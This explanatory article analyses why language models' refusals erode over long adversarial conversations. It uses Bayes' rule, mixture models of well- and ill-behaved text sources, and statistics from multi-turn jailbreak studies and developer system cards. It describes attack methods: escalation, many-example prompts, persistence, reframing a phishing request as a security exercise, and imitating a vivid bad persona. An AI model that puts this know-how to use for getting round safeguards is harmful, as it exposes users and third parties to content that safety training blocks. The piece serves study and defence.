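# Why language models produce harmful output under long adversarial conversations

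## Chat models, refusals and Bayes' rule

A chat model is a language model (a program that predicts text) that its developer has trained to answer users as a helpful assistant. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. An adversarial conversation is one in which the user tries to get the model to comply with such a request. A model that refuses a harmful request at the start of a conversation will sometimes comply with the same request at the end of a very long prompt or after many turns of pressure.

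The main explanation, among several competing ones, is that the accumulating text acts as evidence that changes the model's implicit estimate of what kind of conversation it is in, and its replies change accordingly. This explanation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how the estimate changes.

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

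Developers train a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous collection of documents, such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts well what comes next. Predicting well depends on recognising who is writing, because a speech by Barack Obama continues differently from a quarrel on a web forum. It also depends on keeping track of characters' goals. To sensibly continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, the model has to track what each of them wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters, including real people, fictional people, and AI systems from novels and films. Pre-training alone does not make any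 of these characters the default.

Even so, a pre-trained model will act as a crude assistant if its prompt calls for one. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples in the text change the model's behaviour without further training, so its weights stay the same. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example, a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ending with "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 gives "Polish" as the most likely next word, though the prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities. The same principle applies to a prompt full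 of examples of a badly behaved assistant.

Developers now rely mostly on a second stage, post-training. They run the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and behave well. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a method called safe completions, in which the model learns to give as much help as the safety limits allow, which may mean a partial or high-level answer rather than an outright refusal.

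Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think that nearly all the characters a model learned in pretraining survive post-training. In their view, post-training refines one character, the Assistant, and makes it the default, but the model can still produce the others. They report that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem but continued the text as though the request were a line in a data file. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening lines of a document on making anthrax, with no assistant anywhere in the text, it changed the subject every time. Safety training evidently affects more than the Assistant character for at least some extreme content, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their view is. The Bayesian account requires this view to be at least partly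 right, because no user input could bring back an ill-behaved character that safety training had erased completely.

### What the model reads before each reply

The context is all the text the model reads before its next reply, including its own earlier replies. A chat model keeps no separate memory of having refused something two turns ago. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* says that each reply "becomes part of the input for the next turn". According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, software that talks to a Claude model normally sends the whole history with every request (a trial feature lets the server hold the history for a few minutes instead). The same page says that the sender can write the earlier assistant turns instead of using replies from the model.

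To a text predictor, an assistant turn is evidence about what sort of assistant is speaking, regardless of who wrote the turn. The effect is clearest within a single reply. Marks and colleagues argue that once a reply opens compliantly, the most likely continuation is also compliant. Whether a compliant reply also makes the *next* reply more compliant is an empirical question that is harder to settle.

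A conversation can hold a lot of such evidence, because the newer Claude models accept up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for thousands of short exchanges. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, so a model may lose track of an instruction or an early warning sign even if its estimate of what is going on hasn't changed. In very long conversations, the server can replace the oldest turns with a summary, so the model no longer sees exactly what was said in them.

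### Four kinds of long context

A many-example prompt is a single prompt containing many examples of an assistant behaving in a given way. The sender writes both sides of each exchange, so no conversation has taken place. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using prompts with up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answers yes-or-no questions about itself as, for example, a psychopath would, followed by one new question. A few examples barely changed the model's answers. As the number of examples grew, the answers shifted towards the psychopath's over a fairly narrow range, then levelled off.

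In an escalating conversation, the user moves by small steps from harmless requests to a harmful one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that a single message may look harmless while the pattern across a long conversation does not. The long context ought to help the model, since the earlier messages show where the later ones are heading, and OpenAI trains its models to use that context. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an ordinary-looking request can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, and the model should become more cautious as such signs build up. An explanation of escalation has to account for why models sometimes produce harmful output despite this extra information.

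Plain persistence is a simpler method, in which the user repeats a refused request, perhaps in other words. Chance alone may explain some of its success. A model that complied with a request 1% of the time, with each attempt independent of the last, would comply at least once in fifty attempts about 39% of the time. Persistence is harder to explain with a Bayesian account, because every refusal stays in the context and, taken as evidence about the assistant, should make the next refusal more likely.

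In the remaining kind of long conversation, the user has no hostile aim. People talk to chat models at length about emotional or philosophical subjects, and the safeguards can weaken there too. OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", which describes the problem more than it explains it. In May 2026 the company reported that new training had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures suggest that training can reduce the problem, but they come from internal tests built around difficult cases, and OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so it is hard to tell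 how much of the problem remains. If a model's behaviour drifts even when the user isn't pushing it, perhaps because its replies move away from the Assistant character, then pressure from the user cannot be the whole explanation.

### Bayes' rule in odds and log-odds

Let H be a hypothesis, for instance that a conversation is malicious, and let E be some evidence, such as a message. The prior is the probability of H before the message arrives, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule in its usual form is

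P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that message if the conversation is malicious. Writing the same equation for "not H" and dividing one by the other removes P(E), which is the awkward term to compute, and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is under H than under the other hypothesis. A ratio of 1 means the message leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means the message is evidence against H.

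Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is malicious, so that the prior odds are 1 to 999, and that the user sends five messages, each four times as likely in a malicious conversation as in a benign one. Five factors of four multiply to 1,024. The posterior odds are 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%. Here is the same calculation message by message, with two further messages of the same strength:

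| Messages | Odds, malicious to benign | Probability malicious | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | −6.91 |
| 1 | 4 : 999 | 0.4% | −5.52 |
| 2 | 16 : 999 | 1.6% | −4.13 |
| 3 | 64 : 999 | 6.0% | −2.75 |
| 4 | 256 : 999 | 20.4% | −1.36 |
| 5 | 1,024 : 999 | 50.6% | +0.02 |
| 6 | 4,096 : 999 | 80.4% | +1.41 |
| 7 | 16,384 : 999 | 94.3% | +2.80 |

The last column holds the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each message adds the same amount, log 4 or about 1.39, and the total climbs in a straight line:

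log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The probability that the conversation is malicious rises to only 6% over the first three messages, then to 80% over the next three. Steady evidence can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour, much like the one Bigelow and colleagues saw with many-example prompts. A smaller prior delays the change by less than one might expect. If only one conversation in a million were malicious, it would take ten such messages, twice as many as before, to bring the probability to about 51%.

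This calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we fix which hypothesis is true. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) states this assumption when it sets out the same step-by-step rule. Real messages often violate it. If messages two to five merely reword message one, they add little evidence, and the combined ratio should be closer to 4 than to 1,024. With a ratio of 4, the posterior would be about 0.4%.

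The choice of what H is about matters more for harmful output. A hidden variable is an unobserved fact that the model has to infer from the context. If that variable is the user's intent, the model in the example ends up with good reason to refuse, since it now rates the user as more likely malicious than not. For the evidence to lead to compliance, it has to bear on something else, such as the character of the assistant whose replies the model is predicting. Formal versions of the account usually take this second approach and describe the model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved text source. The same message can raise both the probability that the user is malicious, which favors refusal, and the probability that the assistant is ill-behaved, which favors compliance.

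### What "Bayesian" means for a language model

The idea that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference goes back to Xie and colleagues. In their theory every training document has a hidden concept behind it, roughly the kind of document it is, and a predictor has to infer the concept in order to continue the text. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

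As the examples in a prompt accumulate, the second factor concentrates on the concept they share, which increasingly determines the output. In the Einstein prompt, that concept is a biographical article. The proof of this result assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that the shared concept was among those in training, and that each example carries enough information to outweigh the oddity of the prompt's format. It covers only an idealised pre-trained predictor, so applying it to a chat model after safety training is an extrapolation.

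Calling a language model Bayesian here means claiming that its outputs change *as if* it were updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. The model may or may not compute a prior, a likelihood and a posterior internally. Its behaviour and its internal computation need not match, because many different beliefs lead to the same choice.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for the gap directly. Over five rounds, a model had to infer a user's preferences and recommend one of three flights. A version of Gemma-2 9B trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian adviser agreed with that adviser 84% of the time. A version trained on the user's true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the original model was close to chance. The team could read approximate priors and posteriors from the imitator's middle layers, and altering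 them changed its recommendations to some extent. But how accurately they could read a belief did not predict how closely the model's choices followed the ideal ones. Even on a small, tidy problem, a model trained to act like a Bayesian only partly reasons like one internally.

Models without such training do worse when researchers ask them for probabilities. Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the context, though they did far better when they could reason at length and run code. They also cite earlier work reporting that models weigh evidence by its position in the context. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order, so if the order of messages matters in an escalating conversation, independent updating on a fixed set of hypotheses cannot be the full explanation.

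None of this refutes the as-if claim, which concerns the probabilities implied by a model's replies, not the ones it states on request. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) concludes that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and that a belief inferred from a model's outputs generally predicts those outputs better the more capable the model is. For long prompts, the most direct support comes from Bigelow and colleagues, whose formula starts from the log-odds sum above. They fitted it to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and its predictions for the probabilities of answers left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual values, averaged over five sets of questions. However, the formula predicted averages over many prompts, and the tests involved only two hypotheses. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the model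 carries out the updating.

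## How refusal rates change as a conversation grows

Studies of long adversarial conversations report two failure rates. The cumulative failure rate is the share of conversations in which the model has given at least one unsafe reply so far. The per-turn failure rate is the share of replies at a given turn that are unsafe. The cumulative rate cannot fall as conversations get longer, and it can rise even if the model ignores everything said earlier. The per-turn rate can rise, fall or stay flat, so it is the one to use when testing whether a longer context changes the model's behaviour.

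### What retries do on their own

If a model has a 2% chance of giving an unsafe reply on each turn, independently of the other turns, the chance of n safe replies in a row is 0.98^n. The cumulative failure rate is therefore 1 − 0.98^n.

| Turns so far | Per-turn failure rate | Cumulative failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% |

After 100 turns, a user has obtained an unsafe reply in 87% of conversations, even though the model is exactly as likely to refuse at turn 100 as at turn 1. A high success rate in long conversations is therefore not evidence that the longer context made the model less likely to refuse, since more turns also give the user more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, raises the same problem for comparisons between attack methods, since a method with a higher success rate may have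 had a larger search budget.

A rising per-turn rate of harmful output is better evidence that the length of the conversation matters, because independent retries can't produce one. It still isn't conclusive, because the user's later messages may be more cleverly worded, and the message that worked at turn 50 might have worked at turn 1 too.

Some researchers track the cumulative rate with a tool from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a safety-training method for models that handle images as well as text, uses it to estimate the share of conversations with no failure up to turn t:

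S(t) = product over turns up to t of (1 − d / n)

Here n is the number of conversations that had not failed before a given turn, and d is the number that fail for the first time at that turn. Without the new training, S(t) often fell below 0.5 within the ten turns of the test, meaning more than half of the conversations had failed. The new training raised S(t) and moved failures to later turns. The fraction d/n is easy to misread because it covers only the conversations that have not yet failed, which are not a typical sample.

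### Why pooled retry curves can follow a power law

Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others, and pooling them changes the shape of a retry curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed repeated attempts on 159 harmful requests from a standard test collection. The attempts were independent, so no context built up between them. If a single attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

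1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of still having no success, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern for each request separately. The average over all requests behaved differently for most of the models:

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ a × k^(−b)

This is a power law whose constants a and b depend on the model. It approaches complete success far more slowly than an exponential does.

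A simple case shows where the power law comes from. If the requests' probabilities of success on a single attempt, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that have not succeeded after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 10% of requests after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If every request had a probability of one half, fewer than 0.1% would be left after just ten. The difference comes from the very hard requests. The chance that any one of them has still not succeeded falls exponentially, but so slowly that they dominate the average once the easy ones have succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The exception to the power law, a small open model called Llama 3 8B, is consistent with this result. Every request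 eventually succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

The shape of a pooled retry curve therefore reflects the mix of requests, and a model that never changes would produce the same curve. The same mixing can even make a model seem to get safer. If the requests' chances of success per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the requests succeed at the first attempt, a third of the remaining ones at the second, and a quarter of what then remains at the third. The success rate falls only because the easier requests tend to succeed early and drop out. Power laws in the number of examples in a many-example prompt need a separate explanation, because there the context does grow between measurements.

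### Both rates in the same conversations

*TAF-MED* (2026) reports per-turn and cumulative rates of unsafe replies for one set of 4,000 three-turn conversations, in which users said they intended to treat themselves medically. The per-turn rate was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. The cumulative rate was 71.6%.

If the model's failure rate had stayed at 26.4%, three independent attempts would have produced a cumulative rate of about 60%. At the three measured rates, the cumulative rate would have been about 87% if failures were independent. The actual rate was well below 87%, so failures clustered in some conversations, and more conversations stayed safe throughout than independent failures would predict. This clustering could come from differences between the models and questions, or from a tendency for one unsafe reply to lead to another.

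The jump between the first and second turns is too large for retries to explain, and it occurred in every model tested. Of the 2,915 conversations that opened with a clearly safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. But if the follow-up messages asked for more specific guidance than the opening ones did, that change in the questions explains part of the jump. The drop at the third turn also doesn't fit a steady erosion of refusals. Models with safer first replies were not always safer later. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), yet 96.2% of its initially safe conversations later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

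### Following conversations to the 51st reply

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) followed conversations well beyond three turns. It tested three open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Conversations opened with a request either for specialised medical advice that should come from a clinician or for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the original goal. Llama Guard 4, Meta's language model for classifying content, marked every reply as safe or unsafe.

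Salmani and Lewis measured conversation length by depth, which counts messages from both sides. The opening request is at depth 0 and the model's replies are at odd depths, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st.

For short conversations, the researchers explored every branch of a tree. The model wrote two alternative replies to the opening request, the simulated user wrote two alternative follow-ups to each reply, and so on down to depth 11, which gives 2,048 complete paths. They built ten such trees for each model and request, each from a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in generating text). This approach is impossible for long conversations because the number of branches doubles with every message. For those, they sampled 50 unbranched conversations for each of 50 seeds and followed each conversation to depth 101, for a total of 2,500 conversations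 per model and request.

The share of replies that the classifier marked safe fell in all six combinations:

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
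| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe-response rate fell from 96% at the first reply to 49% at the sixth, then more slowly to roughly 30% over the next 45 replies. The decline began around depth 3 or 4.

These are per-turn rates, because conversations continued after an unsafe reply and were still counted. If each turn were an independent retry, the rate would stay the same across each row. A mix of easy and hard requests can't explain the change either, because each row covers one request to one model and no conversation drops out. The remaining explanations are a change in the user's messages or an effect of the accumulated context.

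Salmani and Lewis tried to tell these apart by running the same classifier on the simulated user's messages, which generally became safer as the conversations went on. After depth 30 to 40, the classifier marked about half or more of them as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too. This is decent evidence for an effect of history, though a message that looks harmless on its own can still serve the original goal, for instance by asking for more detail on an earlier answer. The classifier is also a language model, and Salmani and Lewis note that an increasingly adversarial conversation could affect its scores when it rates replies in full context.

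Even if the conversation history causes the decline, the study can't show which part of it is responsible. The number of turns, the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier replies all grew together, and Salmani and Lewis say they have not isolated length as the cause. Refusal rates would also fall if a model had a fixed chance at each turn of giving its first unsafe reply and rarely recovered afterward, since more conversations would have passed that point by each later turn. The context would still matter, but only through the model's own unsafe replies. Because the study used two requests, its results show that a large decline can happen but not how common it is.

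### Ten rounds against frontier models

A smaller experiment on stronger models gave nearly the opposite result. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on five harmful goals, including a phishing email and a fabricated academic abstract. Each model had one conversation per goal, making fifteen conversations in total, and each conversation lasted up to ten rounds. A version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote the adversarial messages. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it to do so because ordinary models often refuse. In his preliminary runs, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write such messages.

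The three tested models also judged each reply, scoring it from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). A conversation ended and counted as a failure once at least two of the three scores for a reply reached 4.

Four of the fifteen conversations failed, three of them in the first round. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email in round one, then complied in round two after the opponent presented the request as a security exercise. In the other eleven, scores varied somewhat in the early rounds and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models detected persistent hostile intent and became more resistant to it, as one would expect if a model uses the conversation to infer what the user wants.

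The falling failure rate has other possible explanations. Each conversation ended at its first failure, so later rounds contained only combinations of goal and model that had already proved resistant. The rate was therefore likely to fall even if no model's behavior changed. This doesn't explain why scores also fell within the conversations that continued, but the opponent's behavior might. In earlier 30-turn runs, the opponent tended to abandon its goal after about 15 turns and start thanking the other model for its insights. A message that no longer asks for anything harmful will get a harmless reply. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and instructed the opponent to stay on task, which reduced the problem but may not have eliminated it. The opponent also refused to write a message three times, all in conversations with Gemini, which made Gemini look slightly more resistant than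 it was.

The sample is also very small. Four failures in fifteen conversations is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 52%. The other eleven conversations each ran for eight more rounds after round two without a failure. That makes 88 rounds, or at least 85 after excluding those lost to the opponent's refusals. This rules out rates close to those Salmani and Lewis found, at least for these goals and this opponent. It doesn't rule out a steady failure rate of 2% per round, which would produce no failures in 85 rounds about 18% of the time and would still give the cumulative rate of 87% over 100 rounds.

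By the sixth round, the open-weight models were giving about half as many safe replies, so ten rounds should have been enough to show a similar decline. The difference between the studies must come mainly from the models, the requests, the simulated users or the scoring.

The refusal scores are not fully reliable. Owiredu-Ashley found that his judges agreed on clear cases, including all four failures, and disagreed mostly over whether a refusal was flat (score 1) or soft (score 2). For example, they gave GPT-5.2's first refusal of the phishing request scores of 1, 2 and 1, and he considers both readings defensible. They also differed in how often they gave a 3, the score for replies with general but not usable information. He reports that in several rounds without a failure, relying on one judge would have given the wrong verdict. All the judges were language models, so their agreement measures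 consistency, not accuracy. In each conversation, one judge scored its own model's replies, and about 112 judgements per model were too few to tell whether that made the scores more lenient. Disagreement about soft refusals hardly affects a count of outright failures, but it can substantially affect any claim that a model is gradually becoming more compliant.

### What developers report

Developers have far more conversations to work with than outside researchers, but their published figures are hard to compare. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long chats. Two months later, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the company also put the updated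 model's reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. The meaning of that figure depends on whether it measures conversations or replies. A 95% success rate per conversation means 5% of conversations contain a failure, whereas the same rate per reply, if failures are independent, gives a 50-reply conversation a 92% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scores multi-turn tests by the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, which is a cumulative measure. In these tests, another Claude model plays a user with a set persona, aims and tactics. Anthropic tested Opus 5 both through the API, the interface that software developers use, and on its consumer site, claude.ai, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) includes safety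 guidance.

| Topic | Setting | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | API | 99.28% | 69% (±9) |
| Suicide and self-harm | claude.ai | 100% | 90% (±9) |
| Child safety | API | 100% | 86% (±4) |
| Child safety | claude.ai | 100% | 99% (±2) |

Retries alone probably don't explain these gaps. If each reply had a 99.28% chance of being safe and turns were independent, the share of conversations without a failure would take about 51 turns to fall to 69%, and a model that never failed on single replies would have no failures to accumulate. But the two columns come from different tests. The single-reply score measures whether a reply facilitated harm, while each multi-turn score uses a topic-specific rubric and comes from conversations in which the user tries to steer the model. In conversations about suicide, Anthropic criticised Opus 5 for long, circuitous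 replies and for suggesting contested harm-reduction methods, so a poor score on that topic doesn't necessarily mean that the model stopped refusing. The gaps show that a model can do well on single replies and still do poorly in conversations, but they don't show how the failure rate changes from one turn to the next.

The card also includes a child-safety test in which a longer conversation helped. Opus 5 at first treated a request for research on grooming tactics as well-meant and gave too much detail, then refused when later turns made the bad intent clearer. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models did about where a request is heading.

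### From open-weight models to commercial ones

Frontier models are unlikely to show declines nearly as steep as those Salmani and Lewis measured. They tested small models, with 3 billion to 26 billion weights, without the additional safeguards that companies put around their products. OpenAI, for example, automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as going against the model's safety training. The *ADVERSA* results, though limited, show no gradual erosion in three much stronger models.

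The direction of the change is more likely to carry over to commercial models, at least for some subjects. In *TAF-MED*, GPT-5.4 Mini, a commercial model, was among those that gave unsafe replies more often at the second turn. Those conversations were about medical advice, which was also the subject on which each open-weight model ended up least safe. Helpful and harmful answers are harder to tell apart there than for malicious code, and a user can move gradually toward a harmful one by asking for slightly more detail each time. A cleaner test would put the same final request at the end of histories that differ in only one respect, such as their length or whether the model refused earlier requests, and compare only the replies to that final request.

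## A Bayesian model with a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (ICML 2024, first released in April 2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues use Bayes' rule to predict how much accumulated context it would take to lower a model's refusal rate. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, they treat a chat model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved text source and calculate how a prompt changes the proportions.

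### Behaviour scores and the mixture

The framework scores one kind of behaviour at a time, such as politeness or helpfulness. A function B gives every sentence a number from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for that behaviour. A rude order to see a doctor might score well for helpfulness but badly for politeness. A model's expected score is the average of B over the sentences it might write next, weighted by their probabilities.

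The mixture comes from the training data. A language model learns from many sources, some polite and some abusive, so Wolf and colleagues treat its output as a weighted sum of the kinds of text those sources contain. They then sort the sources into two groups and add up each group:

P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the model assigns to a whole text s, P₋ is the ill-behaved component and P₊ is the well-behaved one. The weight α is the prior of the ill-behaved component, meaning its share before the model has processed any text. In this picture, safety training makes α small.

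A third quantity, γ, measures how badly the ill-behaved component acts. It is a negative number, and the component's expected score must be γ or lower *whatever text comes first*. If γ is −0.8, no prompt can raise the component's expected score above −0.8.

Suppose the ill-behaved component scores −0.8, the well-behaved one scores +0.9, and α is 0.01. The model's expected score is 0.01 × (−0.8) + 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.88, which is close to the well-behaved component's score. If a prompt raised the ill-behaved component's weight to one half and the two scores stayed the same, the expected score would drop to 0.05.

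### How a prompt changes the weights

To find the probability of a next sentence x after a prompt s, divide the probability of the two together by the probability of the prompt alone. With the mixture substituted in, this gives

P(x | s) = [α P₋(s) P₋(x | s) + (1 − α) P₊(s) P₊(x | s)] / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)]

The result is another mixture of the same two components, each now continuing the prompt, but with a new weight w in place of α:

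w = α P₋(s) / [α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)]

Dividing w by 1 − w removes the denominator:

w / (1 − w) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, with α as the prior, w as the posterior and P₋(s) / P₊(s) as the likelihood ratio. Any predictor whose probabilities for whole texts form a mixture will change its mixture weights in this way, whether or not it reasons about its own character.

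Each component generates the whole text, including the user's messages, so a user's message can be evidence about how the replies will continue. An account based only on the user's intent lacks this step. For the same reason, a harmful request is not automatically strong evidence for P₋. If the well-behaved component includes many conversations in which someone makes such a request and the assistant refuses, it also gives the request a fair probability, and the likelihood ratio stays near 1.

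### Measuring the evidence in a sentence

The remaining quantity, β, is the least evidence that a sentence of ill-behaved text supplies on average. Wolf and colleagues define it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are:

KL(P₋ ‖ P₊) = sum over sentences x of P₋(x) × log [P₋(x) / P₊(x)]

The logarithm is the log likelihood ratio of a single sentence, and the KL divergence is its average over sentences drawn from P₋. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

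Suppose half of the ill-behaved component's sentences are insults, one in ten of the well-behaved component's are, and the two components are otherwise identical. An insult multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by 5, which adds 1.61 to the log-odds. A civil sentence multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which subtracts 0.59. Insults and civil sentences are equally common in ill-behaved text, so such text raises the log-odds by an average of (1.61 − 0.59)/2, or about 0.51 nats per sentence.

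The divergence depends on which component produces the text. In the same example, well-behaved text has nine civil sentences for every insult and shifts the log-odds towards P₊ by 0.37 nats per sentence, rather than 0.51. This difference matters for protective prompts and for the model's own replies.

The main theorem requires the ill-behaved component to differ from the well-behaved one by an average of at least β nats per sentence, however much of the ill-behaved component's own text has come before. The April 2023 version by Wolf and colleagues was stricter and required the gap to persist after any prompt.

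### Theorem 1

Theorem 1 states that if α is greater than zero and the components meet the conditions on β and γ, then for any small margin ε there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

n = (1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

The proof is short. Each sentence sampled from the ill-behaved component adds more than β to the log-odds on average, so n sentences add more than nβ on average. At least one text of that length must do as well as the average, and that text serves as the prompt. After reading it, the model has an expected score of w times the ill-behaved component's score plus 1 − w times the well-behaved component's. Since scores run from −1 to +1, this differs from the ill-behaved component's score by at most 2(1 − w). The odds formula shows that 1 − w shrinks at least as fast as e^(−nβ), and making n large enough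 brings the difference below ε. (The log 4 leaves a little room to spare.)

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues show that *most* texts sampled from the ill-behaved component also work as adversarial prompts once they are long enough. This matters because a theorem about one exceptional prompt would have little practical importance. The required length is at least twice that in Theorem 1, and longer if the evidence varies a lot from sentence to sentence.

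To reach even odds between the components, the evidence has to cancel the prior, which takes log[(1 − α)/α]/β sentences. The guaranteed length in Theorem 1 is greater because it requires the ill-behaved component to dominate almost completely. Here are both, with ε set at 0.1:

| Prior α | Even odds, β = 0.5 | Even odds, β = 2 | Theorem 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9 sentences | 2 | 17 |
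| 1 in a million | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| 1 in a trillion | 55 | 14 | 63 |

In this model, training that makes a behaviour much rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. Cutting α from one in a million to one in a trillion makes the behaviour a million times rarer in ordinary use but adds only 28 sentences to the prompt. Each sentence multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by a fixed factor (about 1.65 when β is 0.5), so the odds grow exponentially with prompt length. At that rate, each tenfold reduction in α adds fewer than five sentences. Only α = 0 would prevent a long enough prompt from eliciting the behaviour, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

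The change is also easy to miss until it is nearly complete. With α at one in a million and β at 0.5, the ill-behaved component has a weight of 0.8% after 18 sentences, 55% after 28 and 99.4% after 38. Someone who tested the model with prompts of up to 18 sentences would see almost no effect.

These lengths count only sentences that carry evidence. A document that both components are equally likely to produce does not change the odds, even if it fills the context.

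Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could serve as a guardrail, since a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt. However, the theorem only gives a sufficient length and doesn't rule out a shorter prompt that carries unusually strong evidence. The April 2023 version assumed that no sentence could shift the log-odds by more than c, so reaching even odds would take at least log[(1 − α)/α]/c sentences. The later versions replaced that limit with a bound on the variance, which allows an occasional sentence to have a very large effect, so no minimum length follows.

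A rarer component can be easier to bring out than a more common one if it is more distinct. In the April 2023 version, Wolf and colleagues also split the model into many personas, each with its own weight and distinctness. A persona with a weight of one in a billion that supplies 2 nats of evidence per sentence would reach even odds with the rest of the model in about ten sentences, if its evidence were equally strong against all the other personas. A general tendency to misbehave with a weight of one in a million, supplying 0.5 nats per sentence, would need 28. They offer this as a reason why getting a model to imitate a vivid bad character can work better than asking for the bad behaviour directly.

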